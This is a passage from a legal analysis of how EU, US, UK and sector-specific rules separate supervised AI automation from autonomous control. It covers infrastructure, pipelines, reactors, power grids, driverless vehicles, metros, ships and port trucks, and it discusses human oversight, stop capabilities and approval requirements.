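| Optimiser that sets a refinery's pressure at night with nobody watching | Autonomous control | Outside Annex III, though product rules may apply |
| Forecast that starts a generator without approval | Depends on who can stop the start in time | Not high-risk according to the draft, but open to challenge under Article 6(1b) |

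The refinery row is the most troubling. Its optimiser has the most freedom and could cause an explosion, but it falls outside Annex III because oil isn't on the list. The safety standards for the refinery's shutdown system still apply, and they would cover the optimiser's effect on the demand rate.

### The filter and the duty of human oversight

A system that falls within Annex III can still avoid the high-risk label through Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

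- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone reviews it properly
- prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files

The filter is for systems that don't materially influence a decision, so the AI's role in the decision matters at this step. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate them. A provider that relies on the filter must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

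The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Giving an operator general background information can be preparatory, but giving a specific recommendation about the case is not, because the recommendation plays "a decisive role" in the decision. The grid assistant names the breakers to open and close, so it couldn't use this exemption even if the operator made every final choice. A tool that only found the relevant pages of the switching manual might qualify, if it fell within Annex III at all. McCann FitzGerald expects the filter to matter little for infrastructure, which seems right, since a system that directly protects a plant does more than preparatory work.

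Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
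- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions come closer than the rest of the Act to distinguishing supervised automation from autonomous control. An operator who can't see what an AI pump controller is doing, or isn't allowed to override it, doesn't meet them. They also require that stopping the system leaves it in a safe state. Switching off an AI that cools a chemical store may be the most dangerous thing an operator can do unless a simpler controller takes over, so a stop button without a fallback wouldn't be enough.

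Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for intervention or require approval of each action. An AI that closes a valve within a tenth of a second might comply if people can monitor it and switch it off between events, even though nobody could stop an individual closure. A sensible authority would accept this for an emergency shutdown and reject it for an optimiser, but would have to base the distinction on the words "appropriate and proportionate".

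Article 14 gives automation bias more attention than is usual in a statute. It singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for people to act on, where a company is most tempted to assume that a human decides. However, it requires only that supervisors be able to remain aware of the bias. A line in a training course could largely meet that duty on paper, and experiments are needed to establish whether awareness improves anyone's decisions.

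The oversight duty also depends on the classification, so it has the same gaps. If a data-centre optimiser isn't a safety component, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to be able to stop it, however freely it acts, though most companies would want a way to do so.

### Machinery under its own regulation

Cranes, compressors and industrial robots come under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027. Under the original AI Act, a high-risk AI system in a machine would have had to meet both sets of rules. The EU's July amendment moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists products that most of the Act doesn't apply to directly.

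The AI Act still determines whether the AI in an automated port crane is high-risk, and the crane's maker still has to work out whether that AI is a safety component. Article 14 no longer applies to the AI directly. Instead, the Commission has to add equivalent requirements, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. The aim is to keep the same level of protection with less duplicated paperwork. If the Commission is late, as it was with the guidelines, no equivalent of Article 14 will be in force for machinery when other products have to comply.

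The Machinery Regulation has some rules of its own, so it won't leave a gap everywhere. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour, which include some machine-learning systems, must not make a machine act outside its defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless vehicles in a container yard, are more demanding. Where such a machine needs a supervisory function, the supervisor must receive warnings of dangerous situations and be able to stop the machine remotely, and the machine must not operate while that function is inactive. This is close to a legal ban on running the machine with nobody in a position to watch it, and the AI Act imposes no such ban on power grids.

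The move also complicates matters for equipment that counts as both machinery and infrastructure. For example, an AI safety component in a water utility's pump could be both. The amended Act specifies which assessment procedure to follow when a system falls under both Annex III and Section A of the product list, but that provision no longer applies to machinery, which is now in Section B. The utility would be unwise to assume that the Machinery Regulation replaces the Annex III rules.

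### SCHUFA and advice that counts as a decision

European data protection law treats advice differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on whether Article 22 can cover a company that only supplies a score.

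The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, a calculated probability that she would repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it explained only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it only gave its customers information and that the bank made the decision.

The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could then avoid the rules on automated decisions by describing its score as preparation, and the bank usually couldn't explain the score because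 it didn't have the formula.

A similar argument applies to a control room. The vendor of a grid assistant may say that the assistant only makes recommendations, while the operator approves nearly all of them and can't explain how the assistant chose them. Under the Court's reasoning, the recommendation would then be the decision. The draft guidelines come close to this view when they call a specific recommendation decisive, but they use the point only to keep a system from being exempted under the filter. For the imbalance forecast, by contrast, they accept that the system strongly influences other companies' decisions and still don't classify it as high-risk.

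SCHUFA doesn't transfer directly to infrastructure, because Article 22 protects individuals against decisions about them, while the AI Act's infrastructure rules aim to prevent accidents. The phrase "draws strongly" is also vague. An operator might approve 98 of 100 plans without checking any, or after verifying each one and finding those 98 good. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but in the second it would be odd to say that the assistant had decided.

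Data protection law could occasionally apply to a utility directly. If an AI used households' personal data to rank them for disconnection during a shortage, and the utility relied heavily on the ranking, the ranking might itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 wouldn't apply if the same AI used only engineering data to choose which substation to disconnect, even though thousands of households could lose power.

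## Applying United States law

American law approaches AI in infrastructure in two ways. Federal rules for pipelines, nuclear reactors and the power grid specify which person must be in charge, and the main ones were in place before companies had AI that could run such equipment. A few newer state laws and bills name AI directly and give duties to whoever uses it to control a facility. (State laws on driverless vehicles are a separate subject.)

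### Who controls a pipeline

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline regulator, has a control room rule for gas (49 CFR 192.631) and another for hazardous liquids such as petrol (49 CFR 195.446). Both use "operator" for the company and "controller" for the person at the screens. PHMSA added the definition of "controller" to the code in a final rule in the Federal Register (2009). It describes a controller as a qualified individual who remotely monitors and controls a pipeline's safety-related operations from a control room through a SCADA system, and who has operational authority and accountability for them.

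An AI can't be a controller under this definition, because it isn't an individual and nobody can hold it accountable, but it can still send commands. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) addresses SCADA systems that detect abnormal conditions and put the pipeline in a safe state without human intervention, and states only that the controllers remain subject to the rule. A company therefore doesn't break the rule merely by letting an AI adjust pump speeds, as long as it still has controllers with authority over the pipeline.

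PHMSA considers the person who decides to be in control, even if someone else turns the valve. A person who watches the SCADA screens and phones a technician to close a valve is a controller, and the technician isn't. A PHMSA (2010) presentation calls this controlling "indirectly, by prompting others to action". By that reasoning, an AI that tells a technician which valve to close is doing a controller's job, although formally it only gives advice.

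The FAQs treat supervisors in a similar way. A supervisor who isn't a qualified controller may advise a controller on general tasks but not on precise actions. Anyone who directs or overrides a controller's specific technical actions is "in control of the pipeline" and must be qualified to make those decisions. These answers are guidance about people and don't mention AI. But if an AI on a petrol pipeline told the controller to cut the third pump to 70% immediately, it would be giving an instruction that PHMSA wouldn't let an unqualified supervisor give.

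An AI that can reverse a setting the controller has just entered is harder to fit into the rule. The company must define the roles, responsibilities and qualifications of "others" who can supersede a controller, and it is hard to see what the company could write about a model's qualifications. Except for an independent safety system, the safer design lets the controller override the AI and prevents the AI from overriding the controller.

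Some of the rule's other duties would limit a badly supervised AI. eCFR's *Control room management*, the government's online copy of the rule for liquids, requires a company to check at least once a year that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. The company must also test, every year, a communication plan for running the pipeline manually. When it changes its displays or equipment, it must verify that the displays match the equipment, and PHMSA includes safety-related values that software calculates. If controllers rely on an AI's estimate of the pressure between two sensors, someone has to verify that estimate. The yearly check on response time concerns alarms, though, so it doesn't guarantee that a controller could stop an AI's command before it took effect.

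The rule also has a gap, because it applies to companies with a controller working in a control room. PHMSA confirms that it doesn't apply to a pipeline with no SCADA system or control room. If a company let an AI run a pipeline and dismissed all its controllers, the wording suggests that the rule would stop applying when it was most needed. PHMSA would probably resist that reading, since it insists that automation doesn't exempt controllers, and other pipeline safety rules would still apply.

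### Who may move a reactor's controls

The nuclear rules are stricter about who handles the equipment. Under 10 CFR 50.54(i), a company may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate a reactor's controls, with limited exceptions. In 10 CFR 55.4, the NRC defines controls as apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level" of the reactor. Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is speeding up or dying down.

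Control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons, are the obvious example. If an AI suggests a rod position and a licensed operator moves the rods, the company complies with the operator licensing rule, even if the operator follows every suggestion without thinking. If the AI moves the rods itself, compliance depends on what "anyone" means in the rule. The word almost certainly means any person. If it included machines, no AI could comply, because the NRC licenses only people, but the rule would also outlaw the automatic systems that shut reactors down in an emergency. On that reading, where "anyone" means any person, the AI would count as part of the plant's equipment. The main obstacle would then be the NRC's review of the plant's design, and the operator licensing rule would add few restrictions.

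The word "directly" also matters, because an AI that manages the turbine or the water returning to the reactor can change the reactor's power without operating anything that counts as a control. The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, explicitly cover such equipment. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows people to manipulate it only while a licensed operator is monitoring plant conditions, but does not require anyone to approve each action.

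### Remote and autonomous reactors

Part 53 is optional for companies and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It still allows only licensed people to manipulate the controls, but it makes the licence much easier to get at plants designed to limit an accident without human action. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* shows that anyone employed at such a plant in a position that may involve manipulating the controls automatically receives a general licence. Its conditions are plainly meant for humans. For instance, licence holders must not drink alcohol in the plant's protected area and must report a felony conviction within 30 days.

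Part 53 also allows load following, which K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says the older rules in 50.54 don't currently permit. In load following, a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals to match expected demand. The eCFR text requires that a licensed operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits be able to immediately refuse a demand that could endanger the plant. During load following, the requirement for a licensed operator to monitor the other equipment doesn't apply.

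Suppose a grid company's AI predicts low demand overnight and its dispatch software signals a reactor to drop from 90% to 60% of full power. This would be a problem under the older rules, but under Part 53 the reactor could follow the signal without anyone approving it, provided its automated control system could reject an unsafe one. The provision doesn't specify whether that system may contain a learned model. The NRC has in effect accepted that a machine can be responsible for rejecting unsafe signals, which makes sense if the machine is simple and well tested, but much less sense if it shares data or software with the AI behind the signal.

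Another set of rules, Part 57, would go further for microreactors, which produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. The NRC says Part 57 would permit designs and operating programmes for remote or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that the rules could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

Part 57 would nevertheless keep licensed people. The NRC acknowledges in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) that at some plants "very long periods may elapse" before anyone has to move the controls by hand. People in a suitable position would keep their general licences throughout, and the company would need a programme to maintain their skills. The NRC doesn't propose a medical requirement for them, because it doesn't expect them to have a role in the plant's safety functions. Such a plant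 could go years without anyone manipulating the controls and still comply with every rule about who may do so.

The NRC published Part 57 as a proposed rule in May 2026. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (Beveridge & Diamond, 2026) notes that the agency specifically asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major reactor change the NRC had finalised under that order. An assessor should check the current text before relying on any detail of the proposal.

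### Who operates the grid

NERC, the grid reliability body, also defines its key role as a human one. NERC's *Standards Authorization Request Form* reproduces an older definition of a system operator as "an individual at a control center" responsible for monitoring and controlling the electric system in real time. That definition covered staff at organisations that balance supply and demand, run transmission lines, coordinate reliability or operate generators.

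NERC then proposed to drop generator operators from the list. NERC's *Project 2010-16 Definition of System Operator* argues that these operators control only their own generators and pass information to others, so they don't have the same view of the whole grid. NERC later adopted the change and kept the word "individual".

An AI can open circuit breakers without conflicting with this definition, which identifies a person but doesn't require that person to give every command. NERC has long accepted automatic commands. Its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2008) defines automatic generation control as "equipment" that adjusts generation from a central location. An AI that did the same work would presumably be equipment too, and the system operator would remain responsible for the grid whether the AI waited for approval or acted after 60 seconds. The definition therefore helps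 identify whom to interview, but it doesn't show how much that person decides. If a company used an AI to run only its own power stations, the people the AI replaced might not have been system operators.

### Montana's statute

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people who own or use computers and software. It lets the government restrict lawful use only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. However, one section imposes a duty on companies that use AI in infrastructure.

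Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI, to develop a reasonable risk management policy when a critical AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part". The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan the deployer has already prepared under federal requirements is enough.

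"In part" is a low threshold. A model that sets the water depth in one tank arguably controls the waterworks in part. But the Act doesn't define "controlled", so it isn't clear whether the duty covers a model whose recommendations operators always carry out.

The word "critical" narrows the duty considerably. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits critical AI to machine-learning systems that developers and deployers intend to make a "consequential decision" or to be a substantial factor in one. "A substantial factor" could include advice, much as the European court's phrase "draws strongly" did in the SCHUFA case. The Act doesn't define "consequential decision" either. The phrase is more familiar from laws on hiring and lending, where it means a decision about a person. Opening a dam's gates is surely consequential, but a company that lets an AI change a cooling setpoint by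 half a degree has no test for whether that decision is consequential.

Several kinds of AI are excluded even if they affect a consequential decision:

- AI for narrow procedural tasks, for improving finished human work, for preparing an assessment, or for detecting patterns in decisions
- common software such as firewalls, databases, spreadsheets, networking tools and "similar technologies"
- technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, makes recommendations, answers questions or generates other content, if an acceptable use policy bans unlawful content

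The first exclusion closely resembles the filter in the EU's AI Act, but it does not require documenting the reasoning or registering the system, and it lacks the filter's limits on AI that detects patterns in decisions.

The exclusion for natural language has no counterpart in the EU filter, and it matters more for control rooms. If the grid assistant writes, "Close breaker 12 and open breaker 7 to relieve the line," and its vendor has a suitable acceptable use policy, the assistant is probably outside the statute. A model that gives the same advice by flashing two symbols on a diagram isn't excluded on this ground, although operators may follow its advice just as often. The condition about unlawful content doesn't make the advice safe, since a dangerous switching plan can be lawful text.

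A language-model agent that can also write setpoints is a harder case. The better reading is that the exclusion covers tools that communicate with users, not agents that operate pumps. But the agent's vendor could argue that a command is "other content" and that the exclusion therefore covers the whole product. The statute doesn't settle the matter, which is a serious weakness in a law about AI that controls infrastructure.

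#### How the shutdown duty disappeared

The first draft was much tougher. Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) had "requiring shutdown capabilities" in its title. The final version, Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), replaced those words with "a risk management policy" and changed the duties to match:

| | First draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any AI system that controls a facility in whole or in part | Only critical AI |
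| Returning to human control | The deployer must be able to disable the AI's control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Running without the AI | The policy must include a fallback and a plan to continue operating | No requirement |
| Checking the policy | Annual review, and testing | No requirement |
| When the policy is due | No separate deadline | After deployment, with no time limit |

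A refinery whose staff had forgotten how to run it without AI would have been in breach under the first draft, but it could comply with the enacted law by producing a reasonable document that described the problem.

There is a case for the change, since human control isn't always safer and shutting down an AI may achieve little if the plant can't run without it. But the first draft had dealt with this by requiring deployers to consider disruptions and keep a working fallback, while the enacted law avoids the difficulty by removing the protection.

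Another edit may matter in future disputes. The first draft's list of compelling government interests included ensuring that an AI-controlled facility could be shut down and returned to human control. The final list includes only ensuring that such a facility develops a risk management policy. A Montana county that tried to require a shutdown switch would have to justify the restriction without that explicit support, though it could still try because the list isn't exhaustive.

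### Bills based on Montana's law

Ohio and New Hampshire have considered their own versions of Montana's statute. Ohio's House Technology and Innovation Committee approved *Am. H. B. No. 392*, which improves on Montana's text in some ways. The risk policy would be due before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards, and it would have to conform to a recognised framework, whereas Montana only requires deployers to consider one. The bill also copies an apparent mistake in Montana's statute, a reference to ISO standard "4200" when the AI management standard is ISO/IEC 42001.

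The Ohio exemption is more useful for separating advice from control. It covers AI that is capable only of "nonexecutive" tasks that are procedural or preparatory, or of implementing decisions that a human has already made. It has no exclusion for natural language. The grid assistant might qualify if it could never send a command without approval. If one setting would let it act without approval after 60 seconds, it is capable of more than the exemption allows, even if the utility has never used that setting. An assessor deciding what the system is "capable" of would therefore examine the same evidence as one tracing its permissions.

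New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1124* (2026) is weaker. It repeats Montana's statement that the government has a compelling interest in risk policies for AI-controlled facilities, but doesn't require anyone to write one. The House passed it in March 2026, and a Senate committee scheduled a hearing for April.

### California's SB 833

California considered requiring human approval of AI plans. According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill began in February 2025 as a statement of intent to ban AI from making or executing a plan on critical infrastructure. A ban on making plans would have ruled out even the advisory grid assistant. Later versions allowed AI to propose plans but required a person to approve them.

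The bill text in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025) covers AI that a state agency uses to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. Someone must monitor the AI in real time, and must review and approve "any plan or action" it proposes before execution. The bill does not cover private utilities, which supply much of California's electricity.

The approval requirement has a large exception. If the agency's oversight staff decide that prior approval is "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency must review the AI's actions periodically instead. An earlier version exempted only existing systems that were critical to state infrastructure, and only where human oversight would cause an immediate pause that would destabilise them. The later wording also covers new systems and lowers the threshold from destabilising the AI system to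 substantially disrupting its operation. Nearly any AI designed to act by itself would be disrupted by having to wait for permission.

The bill needed some exception to its approval requirement. Without one, a state agency that used AI to adjust the pumps on an aqueduct every ten seconds would have to approve 8,640 adjustments a day, and nobody would consider them carefully. An AI that proposed one pumping schedule each evening could easily wait for approval. For the faster system, the bill could have required approval of the limits within which it operates, which is how people supervise most control loops. Periodic review is a poor substitute because reviewers find a bad command only after it has taken effect, and the bill sets no minimum frequency for reviews.

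Even under the exception, the bill would have required real-time monitoring. This is better protection than Montana offers, but the bill didn't require the person monitoring to have the time or the means to stop the AI. An agency could have complied by paying someone to watch a screen without giving them a way to override the AI.

The bill had little opposition at first. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 833* (2025), reports that the industry objected mainly to a requirement to report AI incidents, which McNerney agreed to remove. However, an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters. That probably ended its chances, because the two-year legislative session was about to close.

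The three texts can classify the same system very differently. The next table assumes that each facility counts as critical infrastructure and, for California, that a state agency runs it:

| System | Montana's law | Ohio's bill | California's SB 833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that sets a tank's depth overnight | Covered if the choice of depth is a "consequential decision" | Covered | Needs approval before each change, or periodic review |
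| Grid assistant that recommends switching in plain English and waits for approval | Probably excluded | Exempt only if it can't act without approval | Allowed if someone also monitors it in real time |
| Chatbot that reports whether a relief valve is fit for service | Excluded with a suitable use policy | Probably outside, because it controls nothing | Covered if the agency uses it to oversee the plant |
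| Agent that summarises maintenance records with an engineer's login | Unclear | Covered if its unused access counts as control | Covered if summarising records counts as managing the plant |

The agent in the last row can do the most damage, and none of the three texts clearly covers it. Its assigned task is harmless, but its login lets it write to the equipment. Ohio's exemption comes closest to covering this because it depends on what a system can do, but the duty itself still depends on whether the agent "controls" the facility. A utility could avoid that question by removing the agent's permission to write to the equipment.

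## Applying the rules for driverless vehicles, trains and ships

Transport rules have gone furthest in defining when no person is in control, and the clearest definition is British. Traffic law needs a definition because when a car runs a red light, the police need to know whether anyone was driving it. A law about AI that "controls" a power station can leave the word undefined for years.

### The British definition

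Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment rather than an individual controls its motion, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The Act defines equipment to include software and electronics outside the vehicle, so a car that takes commands from a computer in another city can still be autonomous.

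If control were the only condition, a car would count as autonomous whenever driver assistance was steering and braking, even with an alert driver watching the road. A car would also count as autonomous when its driver steered while reading a text message, if monitoring were the only condition.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a vehicle safe. The Law Commission (2023), which advises on the law of England and Wales, describes a man who set his car's driver assistance to 40 miles an hour on a motorway, moved to the passenger seat, and later pleaded guilty to dangerous driving. If he wasn't watching the road, his car arguably met both conditions. It would still have failed the Act's full "self-driving test", which requires that a vehicle be designed to travel autonomously and be capable of doing so safely and legally. The test applies to one feature of the vehicle at a time, in specified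 places and circumstances, so a car might pass only on motorways in daylight.

The Act's wording concerns whether anyone *is* monitoring, while the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the condition as whether anyone *needs* to. Suppose a company puts an engineer in a truck that can drive safely without one. While the engineer watches the road with a foot over the brake, the truck isn't travelling autonomously under the Act's literal wording, but it can still pass the self-driving test, which concerns what it is capable of. An assessor should record both whether anyone is monitoring the system and whether anyone needs to, because monitoring may be unnecessary or, much worse, needed but missing.

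#### Monitoring and answering an alarm

A person can be ready to respond without monitoring. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose joint report led to the Act, borrow an example from SAE. Someone who hears a telephone ring hasn't necessarily been monitoring the telephone. A vehicle can therefore count as self-driving even if it sometimes asks the person in the driving seat to take over. This request, called a transition demand, must be noticeable and leave the person enough time to respond. The vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime and cope if the person never responds.

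The commissions refused to rely on that person to notice anything else, such as a flood or an ambulance. Research shows that people are bad at passive monitoring, and once they have looked away they can do little about an imminent collision. The Scottish Law Commission also worried that a list of events the person must notice would be based on what the machine can't handle rather than on what an inattentive human can. Control rooms run the same risk when a vendor's manual makes operators responsible for every situation the model wasn't trained on.

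The Act's main provisions are not yet in force. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on a draft in June. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the government decided driving without human monitoring didn't need a separate safety principle, which is reasonable because the Act's test already includes it. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that companies were testing driverless vehicles in the capital but that no fully autonomous passenger service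 had yet launched in Europe.

### SAE's levels and the role of fallback

Engineers usually describe road vehicles with SAE J3016, the standard behind the familiar levels 0 to 5. A flow chart from SAE International assigns the level with five questions:

1. Does the feature control steering or speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is level 0.
2. Does it control both? If not, it is level 1.
3. Does the driver have to supervise it during normal operation? If so, it is level 2.
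4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it isn't operating normally? If so, it is level 3.
5. Does it work only in some conditions? If so, it is level 4, and otherwise level 5.

The third question separates driver support from automated driving. Under SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the person is driving at level 2 and below, "even if your feet are off the pedals". From level 3 up, the person isn't driving while the feature is engaged.

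The fourth question is who performs the fallback when a driving feature reaches its limits. At level 3, a person has to resume driving or bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop. A level 4 feature can bring the vehicle to that stop itself. The boundary is blurred in practice because some level 3 features can also stop the car in certain conditions, and a stop in a traffic lane can count as a minimal risk condition.

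The British test doesn't correspond to either level. SAE expects a level 3 user to notice a burst tyre and pull over without being asked. A vehicle that depends on this fails the British test. But a vehicle can pass while relying on a person to answer a timely transition demand, as long as it can at least make a controlled stop if nobody does. The difference matters if a vendor offers an SAE level as proof that a vehicle needs no supervision.

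### Texas and driverless freight

Texas's 2017 statute on automated vehicles instead treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, meaning its legal driver, for the purpose of traffic laws whenever the system is engaged. This applies whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. The statute also deems the system to be licensed to drive.

This rule covers the driverless trucks that haul freight in Texas. The developer Aurora began hauling loads without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, and driverless trucks were still running in the state in 2026. If one speeds, the system's owner is responsible, so the police don't have to work out who was watching it.

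The rule is a convenient way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't identify who could have prevented the offence. Ownership may also become harder to establish, because a haulage company might buy the truck and its sensors while the developer keeps the software and charges by the mile. The statute doesn't specify which of them would then own the system.

Soon after its launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one, but maintained that the truck didn't need it. The observer's presence doesn't change who the operator is in Texas, but it could under the British wording if the observer was watching the road in order to intervene.

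The Texas rule applies only to automated driving systems, which the 2017 statute defines as systems that can perform the whole driving task, and any fallback manoeuvre, without human intervention or supervision. A company that relies on someone to watch the truck therefore can't use the rule to make the system's owner the driver.

### Metro trains

Metros have carried passengers without drivers for decades. The standard IEC 62290-1 grades them by who performs the basic tasks of running a train:

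| Grade of automation | What staff do | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, on sight | The driver does everything, including keeping a safe distance | Nothing continuous |
| 1, non-automated | The driver accelerates, brakes and watches the track | Enforces safe routes, spacing and, in part, speed |
| 2, semi-automated | The driver watches the track, usually works the doors, and handles emergencies | Accelerates and brakes |
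| 3, driverless | An attendant on board looks after the doors and helps in emergencies | Also protects the train from obstacles on the track |
| 4, unattended | Nobody is needed on board | Everything in normal service, including detecting emergencies |

The change from grade 2 to grade 3 resembles SAE's line between driver support and automated driving, because the driver no longer has to watch the track. Unlike most roads, however, a railway can keep people off the track with fences and platform doors, so the train has much less to detect. A grade 4 metro is therefore evidence about the whole railway rather than the train alone, and the same train might need a driver on an open line.

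Control centre staff still supervise Grade 4 trains, talk to passengers and deal with breakdowns. The grade shows only that the train doesn't need staff on board, so an assessor has to find out separately what the control centre must do to keep it safe.

### Ships and the master

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its treaties between 2018 and 2021:

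- Degree 1: seafarers on board run the ship with automated processes and decision support. Some operations may be unsupervised at times, but the crew is ready to take control.
- Degree 2: people elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- Degree 3: people elsewhere control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- Degree 4: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

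The IMO's degrees of autonomy combine two separate matters, where the people are and who decides. A ship that chooses its own course while a crew sleeps below doesn't fit neatly into any one degree. The IMO meant the degrees as a tool for reviewing its treaties, and they are a poor basis for classifying a particular ship.

The IMO has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Under the timetable it agreed in 2025, it would adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, gather experience with it, and then adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. An assessor should check which version a ship's flag state applies.

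IMO working groups agreed early on that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. British road law, by contrast, allows a vehicle to have no driver and makes companies responsible instead. Keeping a master gives other ships, ports and courts someone to deal with. It could also make the master responsible for decisions they had no chance to make, such as when the ship's software changes course before they can assess the situation.

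### Trucks in warehouses and ports

ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, such as the automated carts that move pallets around a warehouse. It covers powered trucks designed to operate automatically and excludes remotely controlled trucks. Under the standard, a person riding on a driverless truck is neither its driver nor its operator.

The standard relies on equipment and site layout instead of a human watcher. The truck has to detect people in its path and stop, and the company has to prepare the area where it runs, with extra precautions where people lack room to step aside. The standard doesn't address the added hazards of public roads or areas open to the public. The approach could suit a container port, which can fence its yard and train everyone who enters, although it is harder to apply to large vehicles moving outdoors in rain and fog than to carts on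 a warehouse floor.

### One supervisor and ten yard trucks

Suppose a port uses ten driverless yard trucks to move trailers between the quay and a warehouse. One remote supervisor has a camera view from each truck and can send any of them a stop command, but can't steer. The rules differ in how they treat this supervisor, and most of the difference depends on what the stop command is for.

The Law Commission proposed that a remote person is a driver if they steer, brake or accelerate, or if they monitor the vehicle in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions. An intervention can be any input that changes the vehicle's speed or direction, so a supervisor who can't steer can still be a driver. For example, the Law Commission concludes that a person who watches an automated vehicle remotely and applies an emergency brake if a hazard arises would be driving.

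A remote assistant, who only advises the vehicle, isn't a driver. The assistant might look through the cameras, see that an object in the lane is an empty bag, and advise the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle takes the advice into account but still chooses a safe path itself. The Law Commission accepts that the distinction between advising and driving can be unclear. The research body TRL had pointed out that "advising" a vehicle to carry out its emergency stop looks very much like braking.

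The next table compares three ways the port might use the supervisor. The train and ship rows are analogies, because the yard truck is neither.

| Rule | The supervisor watches and stops a truck that misses a hazard | The truck raises an alert and needs the supervisor to stop it | The truck stops itself, and the supervisor helps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Act | Not autonomous, and the supervisor is probably the driver | Probably fails the self-driving test | Autonomous |
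| SAE J3016 | Level 2, with a remote driver | Arguably level 3 | Level 4 |
| Texas statute | The rule making the owner the operator doesn't apply | The same | The system's owner is the operator |
| IEC 62290-1 | Not grade 4, because a person watches the route | No grade fits well | Grade 4 |
| IMO degrees | Closest to degree 3 | Between degrees 3 and 4 | Degree 4, with a human master |
| ISO 3691-4 | Falls short, because the truck must detect people itself | Falls short, because it must also stop itself | Driverless truck, if the site is suitable |
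| Type of control | Supervised automation if the stop arrives in time | Supervised automation if the alert leaves enough time | Autonomous control |

The truck in the middle column is hard to classify. It seems to travel autonomously because nobody is monitoring it, but it isn't safe without a person. The Law Commission would not allow a vehicle to be authorised as self-driving if it needs immediate and safety-critical human input. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* similarly says that remote assistance should not be safety-critical and that the automated system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

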